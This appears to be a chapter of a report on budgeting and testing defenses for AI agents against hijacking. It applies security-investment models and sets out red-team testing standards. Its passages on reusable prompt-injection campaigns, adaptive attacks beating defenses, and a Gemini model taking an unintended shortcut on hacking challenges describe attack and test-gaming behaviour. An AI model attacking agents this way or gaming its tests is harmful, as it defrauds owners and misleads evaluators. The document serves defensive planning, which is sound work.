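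## Dividing a defense budget

A ranking of targets can help a company decide which capabilities to protect first. To decide how much protection to buy, the company also needs to estimate what an attack would cost it and how much each defense would reduce that cost.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) uses four quantities to model how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list.

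- **L** is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one.
- **v** is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm buys no extra protection.
- **z** is the amount the firm spends on extra protection.
- **S(z, v)** is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent z.

Without extra protection, the expected loss is vL. The firm should choose the z that gives the largest

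net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The model assumes that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss.

In the simplest version, S = v / (αz + 1), where α measures how well the spending works. The best amount is then

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

For example, let L be $400,000, v be 50% and α be 0.00001, so that the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk.

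| Spending | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $41,400 (the best amount) | 35.4% | $141,400 | $182,800 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The best amount to spend is 20.7% of the original expected loss. (The paper gives v as 52% for this example, but its result is consistent with 50%.) Spending $100,000 would halve the losses but leave the firm no better off than spending nothing.

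In this version, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. For the two broad classes of risk that Gordon and Loeb studied, the limit is 1/e, or about 37%. In their second class, very weak targets are too expensive to protect. With the same L and α, extra protection is worth buying only if v is between about 10% and 70%.

An agent that obeys almost any stranger may be one of these hopeless cases, but its owner can still limit the damage by removing permissions. The original model leaves this option out because it treats the loss from a breach as fixed. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) distinguishes spending that makes a breach less likely, such as monitoring, from narrow permissions, which reduce the loss if one occurs. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed, so many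 companies could probably reduce their losses by narrowing permissions, without a better AI model.

### When the 37% limit fails

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on agents' actions and says that a company is "over-insuring" if it spends more than about a third of its expected harm on them. This rule is too strict, because the limit depends on conditions that may not hold.

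Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* describes risks that fit Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the figure can approach 100%. Spending this much can be justified because some defenses can remove a threat completely. Suppose $190,000 of work would eliminate a $200,000 expected loss, and half the work would eliminate half the loss. The firm should do all the work, even though it costs 95% of the expected loss.

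Setup costs also raise the percentage. In the example above, a $10,000 setup fee would raise the best total from 20.7% to 25.7% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, and they don't cover cases where one defense protects several systems with related risks.

For profit-seeking attackers, the most important assumption is that defense spending can't deter attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the best policy may be to add no spending, to spend just enough to make attacks unprofitable, or to reduce the harm while attacks continue. In the hypothetical attack on agents with wallets, a $1 spending limit would cut the thief's expected take to one cent per agent, no more than the marginal cost of attacking it. An owner might reasonably spend more than usual to reach that point.

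The 37% figure is still a useful check. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians have extended it to many other kinds of risk. A company with a budget above that figure should be able to say which of the conditions don't hold in its case.

### Waiting for the first attack

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm decides once how much to spend on security, whereas Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who can buy more protection after each attack. The attacker knows what every method costs and uses the cheapest one that is still profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of how the methods rank by cost, but each attack reveals a weak point to fix.

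In their example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows these figures blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the defender would lose. The table shows how the results change as the defender knows less.

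| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought with only one chance to buy | Defenses bought at the start if more can follow | Rounds with an attack, if more can follow | Return on security spending, if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can choose defenses only once suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a return of 31.2%. A defender who waits and reacts to attacks suffers more of them but wastes less money on defenses that no attacker would have tested. With high uncertainty, a defender who can choose only once gives up on defending, while one who can react still blocks the most likely attacks.

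Waiting for an attack before choosing what to fix costs less than guessing if the first attack does limited damage, shows what to fix, and leaves time to fix it. The first attack on AI agents can do more damage because one method may work on many copies. Suppose a company knows of ten possible weaknesses, each costs $10,000 to fix, and criminals will use only one of them. Each hijacked agent costs the company $1,000.

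| Agents hijacked before the fix | Cost of fixing all ten first | Cost of waiting and fixing one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $100,000 | $35,000 |
| 90 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,010,000 |

The other two conditions have also weakened. Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that one patch can stop an ordinary botnet, since every infected machine runs the same attack, but agents that adapt at each step may find another way in. The attacker in Sysdig's May 29 case did something similar, entering through an old flaw and then taking a new route.

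Owners can make waiting safer by limiting the damage from the first attack. They could give a new agent a low spending cap, release it to a few users first, or vary the configuration across copies so that one attack method works on only some of them.

Researchers disagree about how much to spend on detection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a model in which, once attackers are capable enough, the whole budget should go to prevention and to reducing what systems have in common. That result depends on how much detection diverts attackers toward rare but extreme losses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want detection to become a strategic priority, partly because defenders can't respond to an attack they haven't noticed. An owner who plans to fix weaknesses after the first attack needs at least enough detection to notice it.

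### What each defense does to an attacker's profit

If the hypothetical wallet attack reached 100,000 agents, it would earn $79,000. The table applies one defense at a time, with invented effects.

| Defense | Term it changes | Assumed effect | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $79,000 |
| Spending cap | Value (v) | $100 falls to $10 | −$11,000 |
| Narrow permissions | Value (v) | Four in five agents lose their wallets | −$1,000 |
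| Payment delay | Cash-out (c) | The share kept falls from 50% to 25% | $29,000 |
| Varied deployments | Scale (N) | One method works on 25,000 agents | $4,750 |
| Model hardening | Success rate (p) | 2% falls to 1% | $29,000 |
| Takedowns | Fixed cost (F) | The attacker has to develop the attack three times | $39,000 |

Replacing access keys regularly works much like a takedown, because a thief has to steal each new key. It also lowers v by shortening the time a stolen key is useful.

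A defense can deter a criminal by making an attack pay less than the alternatives, even if the attack remains profitable. Varied deployments leave the thief a profit of $4,750, but a criminal who could earn $15,000 from phishing would choose phishing. Takedowns alone would not be enough to make this criminal switch.

Hardening can probably do more than the invented effects imply, since SecPO cut the attack success rate by much more than half. But an agent's owner often can't retrain the model, while almost any owner can set a spending cap or remove a tool.

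### Dividing $1 million among three agents

*Investing in Cybersecurity* recommends four steps: estimate what each breach would cost, estimate how likely it is, combine the two, and then add money in equal amounts as long as each amount saves more than it costs. Suppose a company has up to $1 million to protect three kinds of agents for a year. The figures are invented, but the chances of an attempt follow the ranking of capabilities, so coding agents are the most likely to be attacked, followed by agents that handle payments and then agents that handle private mail.

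| | Coding agents | Purchasing agent | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a criminal tries this year | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected loss | $2 million | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Spending that would halve the expected loss | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The expected loss is the product of the first three rows. For coding agents, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × $5 million = $2 million. Defending the purchasing agent is relatively cheap because a spending cap and a phone call to each new supplier would provide much of the protection.

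If E is the expected loss and h is the spending that halves it, then

expected loss after spending z = E / (1 + z/h)

The first $100,000 spent on coding agents reduces their expected loss to $2 million / 1.25 = $1.6 million, so it saves $400,000. The next table repeats the calculation for each additional $100,000. Each column ends with the first $100,000 increment that would save less than it costs.

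| Each $100,000 | Saved on coding agents | Saved on the purchasing agent | Saved on the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Second | $267,000 | $133,000 | $90,000 |
| Third | $190,000 | $67,000 | |
| Fourth | $143,000 | | |
| Fifth | $111,000 | | |
| Sixth | $89,000 | | |

The company should therefore spend $500,000 on coding agents, $200,000 on the purchasing agent and $100,000 on the mail assistant, even though the mail assistant is the easiest to hijack. This split reduces the expected loss from $3.4 million to about $1.6 million. Dividing the $800,000 equally would leave the expected loss about $130,000 higher.

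The other $200,000 should stay in reserve. The best remaining uses would save only about $179,000, but the money may become much more useful once an attack reveals an unexpected weakness.

The answer depends heavily on figures that no company knows precisely. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to determine the probabilities. A company can at least repeat the calculation with low and high estimates and start with the spending that pays for itself under both.

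### When attackers move

Attackers may respond to a defense by choosing another target. When British banks began requiring PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals switched to using stolen card numbers online and cloned cards at foreign cash machines. Böhme and Moore say the banks hadn't expected criminals to change tactics so quickly.

The defense may still be worthwhile, because attackers usually try the cheapest method first, and their next choice should cost them more or earn them less. But the company has to adjust its budget when attackers change methods. Suppose the new protection leads some thieves to target the mail assistant instead, raising the chance of an attack on it from 20% to 40%. The second and third $100,000 spent on defending the assistant would now save $180,000 and $120,000, so the company should spend its reserve on that defense.

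Thieves may also move to another company. The first company gains as much as if the thieves had given up, but society gains much less. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to include such diverted attacks.

### Attackers without a profit motive

Spies and saboteurs may attack even when they can't profit. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how a group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations in 2025, with agents doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A spending cap would not protect secrets from such a group, and a payment delay would not stop a saboteur from deleting files.

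Companies that might interest these attackers need a separate estimate based on the damage an attack could do, regardless of what the attacker would earn. Some defenses work against both kinds of attacker. Narrow permissions limit what a spy can read as well as what a thief can sell, and isolating agents from important systems limits sabotage. Even states have limited staff and budgets, so raising the cost of an attack may lead them to attack fewer targets, but it is much less likely to protect a target they particularly want.

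### Rare disasters

A 50% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million both have an expected loss of $500,000. A company worth $100 million could survive the first loss but not the second. Because it can't lose more than it owns, its own expected loss from the second is only $100,000, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

Losses on this scale do happen. Surnow reports that a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. A company should therefore first remove any permission that could lead to a loss it can't survive, then divide its budget according to expected loss.

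### Liability and insurance

The company that runs an agent may not bear the whole loss. If customers lose as much through the company's coding agents as the company does, the total expected loss is $4 million. It would then be worth spending $900,000 instead of $500,000 to defend those agents, but the company has no financial reason to spend the extra $400,000 unless customers can recover their losses from the company.

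Liability can give it that reason. Surnow says that courts and regulators usually hold the attacked company responsible, as in the lawsuits against Equifax and the health payments company Change Healthcare. This seems unfair when the company took reasonable care and its software supplier was at fault. But the law on suppliers is unclear, and so is whether AI developers are liable for what their models do. Making suppliers liable would have the most effect where only they can fix the problem, for example by training a model to resist injections.

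Companies can also buy insurance, which Gordon describes in the Smith School's *Insuring Against Cyber Breaches* as part of deciding how much to invest in security. A policy can protect a company from a loss it couldn't survive, but it doesn't prevent the attack. It may also reduce the company's incentive to defend itself, unless the insurer charges less for agents with caps and narrow permissions.

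Agents that share a weakness are also difficult to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever get more than 20. If all the customers use the same agent and one method works on every copy, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve when the customers share a weakness.

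### The Five Eyes guidance

On April 30, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026; NSA, 2026). The advice is stricter than a profit-and-loss calculation would be. It says organizations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and should never give them unrestricted access.

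Much of its detailed advice matches the defenses above. It recommends the fewest possible permissions, credentials that expire when a job ends, limits on how fast an agent can act, and isolation of risky agents. People should approve any action that is hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also recommends giving agents little access at first and expanding it gradually, which keeps the first attack small.

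In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The agent's records make the payments look legitimate.

The guidance lists dozens of measures without estimating their costs or ranking them by priority, so it can't replace a budget. But it raises the option of not using the agent, which the $1 million example left out. Even after the recommended spending, the purchasing agent costs the company $200,000 in protection and about $267,000 in expected losses. Unless the agent is worth more than $467,000 a year, the company should restrict it further or turn it off. Choi finds that even a more capable model can be a reason to use AI less, if potential losses are high and the company must give the model wider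 access to get the benefits.

ASD's ACSC also tells organizations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. If the purchasing department gets the savings while the security department pays for the losses, neither has much reason to weigh the savings against the losses.

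## Deciding what to test

A defense budget depends on estimates of how often attacks succeed, and companies get those estimates from tests. Testing costs money too, and no company can try every attack on every capability. Considering what attackers stand to gain can help companies decide which tests to run first, how long testers should keep trying, and what counts as passing.

### Pricing an attack phase by phase

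Google DeepMind has built a set of tests around attackers' costs. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation. They want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, much as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

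To choose which attacks to test, the researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past break-ins. They chose seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, and exploiting flaws that the vendor doesn't know about.

Next, they asked ten of Google's hacking experts to estimate what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses for every phase, assuming a Google expert of median skill did the work. The experts then reviewed one another's figures. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

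| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or other tools | 9 of 13 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 4 of 13 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
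| Installation | Makes the foothold last | 2 of 13 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the hacked machines | 3 of 13 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 of 13 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The last figure comes mostly from one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Without it, the average cost of that phase is $16,500.

By these estimates, an AI system that made weaponization free would cut the cost of an average attack by 36%, or by 55% if it made reconnaissance free as well. A thief who can't find enough money mules would benefit even less, because none of the seven phases covers cashing out. A version of the framework for profit-seeking crime would need to add cashing out as an eighth phase.

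The researchers then tested whether AI could do the expensive work. They used 50 hacking challenges that the company Pattern Labs had kept private, so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on hiding from defenders, 30% on writing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws.

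The model was best at hiding, but that skill would not save attackers the most. Rodriguez and colleagues say that hiding matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together make up less than 10% of the average cost of an attack. An attacker may still value hiding as protection against arrest, a risk the cost estimates exclude.

The framework's final step is a "cost differential score" that measures how much cheaper a model makes each phase. The paper gives success rates and a color-coded chart of possible savings, but no dollar figures comparing a phase with and without AI. The method still helps in choosing tests because it identifies the phases where automation could save attackers the most.

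### What Google and others did next

Google has used the cost estimates to interpret its tests of later models. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models, although it found an unintended shortcut in two of them. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 new ones, none of which Gemini 3 Pro solved. Each new challenge simulates a complete multistage attack, and together they cover all seven kinds of attack in the framework.

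That result is a year old. In September 2026, a thief used AI agents to break into at least 27 online retailers, so a current model might well solve some of the new challenges.

Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. This is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability, but it hides the cost of using that ability, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

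Other researchers divide attacks differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and notes that attackers don't always follow them in order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an approach in which experts translate a model's benchmark score directly into a risk estimate. This is quicker than estimating the cost of each phase, but it gives defenders less information about where to intervene. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks where a model would help attackers most.

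### A standard for one's own agent

The DeepMind framework measures how much AI helps attackers. A company that wants to know whether its own agent is worth hijacking could use a simpler standard, which is that a hijacking should cost much more than the thief could keep:

A ≥ M × v × c

Here A is the cost per successful attack, including the cost of failed attempts, v is the value a hijacker could take from one agent, c is the share of that value left after cashing out, and M is a safety margin.

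Suppose a company sells a shopping agent that can spend up to $100 without approval, and a thief could keep half of what the agent spends. Testers find that a successful attack costs $300, the same as the earlier estimate for the model with SecPO when the attacker gives up early. That is six times the $50 the thief could keep.

The margin has to cover errors in the test and changes before the next one. Testers who see only a few successful attacks could easily overestimate the cost by a factor of two. If the price of a given level of AI ability falls 13-fold a year, an attack becomes 1.9 times cheaper in three months. Multiplying the two gives 3.8, so a margin of five should be enough for a company that tests every three months, and the shopping agent passes. With tests every six months, the margin would have to be more than seven, and the agent would fail.

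Raising the cost of an attack to the same $300 would not be enough to protect a coding agent that gives an attacker a way into a company's systems. Criminals charge an average of $439 for such access, so with a fivefold margin, hijacking the agent should cost at least $2,200.

*TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per success in the same way for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. It then divides the result by the cost of attacking an undefended model. On that scale, SecPO would score about 185 against an attacker who never gives up early. The ratio is useful for comparing defenses, but it doesn't show whether an agent is safe enough, because a seven-cent attack made 185 times as expensive still costs only $13.

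### When one attack works on many customers

The shopping agent passed because the calculation included a $300 cost for each customer attacked. But the thief might spend $300 once and reuse the same text on other customers.

Suppose the text works on 5% of other customers' agents, delivery costs one cent per agent, and the attack reaches 10,000 agents before the company blocks it. The thief hijacks 500 agents, keeps $25,000 and spends $400. Each hijacking costs 80 cents instead of $300, so an agent that passed the standard is now a very profitable target.

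The company should therefore apply the standard to the whole campaign. If F is the cost of developing the attack, m is the cost of reaching one more agent and p is the success rate, the attack stays within the standard only while the number of agents it has reached is no more than

F / (M × p × v × c − m)

This is the break-even scale from the profit formula with a safety margin. The table shows the results for the shopping agent with a margin of five, assuming F stays at $300.

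| Spending limit | Success rate on other agents | Thief keeps, per agent reached | Agents the attack can reach before it fails the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | $2.50 | 24 |
| $10 | 5% | $0.25 | 241 |
| $10 | 1% | $0.05 | 1,250 |

Few companies could stop an attack after 24 customers. Stopping it after 1,250 seems more realistic, especially if the company can see when many agents suddenly start paying the same new recipient. Testers should also run a harmless imitation of the attack and count how many agents it reaches before anyone intervenes.

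They also need to know the cost of developing a reusable attack, which is higher than the cost of one success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this for jailbreaks by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate attacks tried and the number of attempts per candidate. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker checks that a candidate works reliably.

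For example, suppose one candidate in 200 is reusable, a full check takes 100 attempts, and each attempt costs one cent. Fully checking all 200 candidates costs $200. Trying each candidate five times first, then fully checking only the best 20, costs $30. Testers who use the first method would make the agent look almost seven times as expensive to attack as it is.

### Fixing the budget instead of the number of attempts

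Test results often give the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, such as 800, but the price of an attempt varies widely. In the SecPO experiment, 800 failed attempts on the best-defended model cost about $123 with the original attacking model. They would cost less than $2.50 with the cheaper models that Chen and colleagues later used. $100 would therefore pay for about 650 attempts with the original model and more than 32,000 with the cheaper ones.

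A limit on attempts therefore makes a test less realistic as AI gets cheaper, because real attackers can afford more attempts each year while the testers still stop at 800. A fixed dollar budget buys more attempts as prices fall. Like the equal computing budgets that Damianakis and Psounis used, it also allows a fair comparison between attackers whose attempts differ in price.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows a good way to present the results. It plots the share of hacking challenges a model solved without its fees exceeding a given budget, as that budget rises. A similar curve would show an agent's owner whether most successful attacks cost $2 or $200, which a single success rate can't show.

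Another proposal, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), gives too little weight to the attacker's costs. It gives an immediate success a score of 1 and lowers the score as the attacker needs more steps, but in its experiments a success never scores below 0.8. At 15 cents per attempt, an attack that works the first time costs 15 cents and one that takes 800 attempts costs $120, a difference that would matter to a thief far more than a 20% lower score suggests.

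The testing budget should depend on how much an attacker could earn. For an attack that works on only one customer, testers of the shopping agent could stop after spending $250, five times the $50 a thief could keep. But a thief could sensibly spend thousands of dollars developing a reusable attack that brings in $25,000. Testing to that level is expensive for one small company, so the supplier of a widely used agent should do it once for all its customers.

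### Adapting the attack and repeating the test

Testers also have to let the attacker adapt to the defense. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Meta-SecAlign also did well in its original tests because the attacks did not adapt to it. According to Chen and colleagues, fixed attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

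A search for attacks can have a high success rate and still miss weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment that compared two ways of searching. One kept reusing what had worked and succeeded in 45.5% of cases, while the other kept exploring and succeeded in 40.0%. But the first found 24 different weaknesses and the second found 81. A company that fixed only those 24 would leave at least 57 others open.

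Most thieves will probably use the cheapest attack they know, so the company should block that one first. The wider search shows how much thieves would then have to spend on the next cheapest attack. If that attack costs only slightly more than the first, blocking the first achieves very little.

A test result also goes out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, because attacks get cheaper. If prices fall at the average rate, the $300 attack on the shopping agent would cost less than $50 after about eight and a half months, and would then be profitable even against a single customer. Testers can do part of the update by applying new prices to their records of old attempts, but they still have to run some new attacks, because lower prices let attackers search for longer and use better models.

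New capabilities can matter even more. If the shopping agent gains access to its owner's mailbox, a hijacker may be able to reset passwords as well as spend $100. That raises v, so the agent may no longer meet the standard even though the model is no easier to fool. The company should recalculate v before it releases any new tool, higher spending limit or longer-lasting login. It should also check whether a stranger can add a capability, as the thief who robbed Grok's wallet did by sending it a membership token.

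### How security teams choose which flaws to fix

Security teams face a similar problem with ordinary software, which has far more known flaws than they can fix at once. Severity scores measure how much damage a flaw could do, but attackers never target most of the severe ones. If a team had randomly chosen 50 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in VulnCheck's count to fix, it would on average have fixed less than one of the 14 that attackers are known to have used.

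Two public resources help teams prioritize software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an international association of security teams, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses data on past attacks and clues such as whether anyone has published working attack code. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used, and federal agencies have had deadlines for fixing them.

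A team might fix everything on the government's list first, then the flaws with high EPSS scores, and leave the rest for routine updates. It would still need to consider what each affected computer does, because EPSS predicts attacks rather than losses. The list and EPSS both depend on somebody noticing attacks, so they work less well for a flaw that a spy uses quietly against a few targets.

### What an equivalent for agents would need

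Work could start now on a list of methods criminals have used against agents, since each entry needs only one confirmed case. Predicting future attacks is much harder, because a predictive model needs many examples of both successful and failed attacks, and only three well-described losses are known in which an agent sent the money. Useful incident reports would contain at least the following.

| Information | Why a prediction would need it |
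|---|---|
| Product, model version and tools | An attack may fail after an update |
| How the instruction arrived | Mail, web pages and add-ons need different defenses |
| Capability used, and whether a person approved the action | Shows which permissions attackers exploit |
| Amount taken and amount kept | Separates the victim's loss from the thief's income |
| Failed attacks and number of agents exposed | Turns a count of incidents into a rate |
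| Time until someone noticed | Helps estimate how far an attack can spread |

If criminals hijacked one exposed agent in 1,000 each month, records covering 100,000 exposed agents would contain about 100 cases a month. That might be enough to produce a crude score within a year. No single organization now sees everything in the table. The model's provider may see the malicious text, the owner sees the loss, and the payment company knows whether the money came back.

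The score would also have to describe something that lasts longer than a single malicious instruction. It could cover agents with a particular combination of capability and exposure, such as those that can send cryptocurrency and read public posts. The organizers could then publish scores without circulating working attacks.

### Testing for harms that don't pay

Tests that look only for profitable attacks would miss attacks by spies and saboteurs, as well as harm that an agent causes without any attacker.

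The DeepMind framework is a useful corrective because its researchers chose the 13 attacks for their impact. The attacks include Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, neither of which was an attempt to make money. The standard for hijacked agents doesn't work for attackers who aren't seeking money.

A company should therefore reserve part of its testing budget for severe harms, whether or not anyone could profit from them. A fifth seems a reasonable starting point, although there is no data on the best share. A power company should reserve more than a clothing shop. A company with $100,000 for testing could spend $75,000 on profitable attacks, $20,000 on severe harms and $5,000 on randomly chosen capabilities and attack routes.

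For severe harms, testers can skip the search for a prompt injection and start with an agent under their control. In an isolated copy of the company's systems, they would order it to delete backups, copy secret files or shut down equipment, and see whether anything stops it. If nothing does, the company should remove the permission or require a person's approval, even if hijacking the agent would cost an attacker $1 million.

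The random tests check whether the ranking is right. A company that tests only the capabilities it expects thieves to want won't find out if it guessed wrong. If random tests find profitable attacks as often per dollar as the targeted ones do, the company needs a new ranking.
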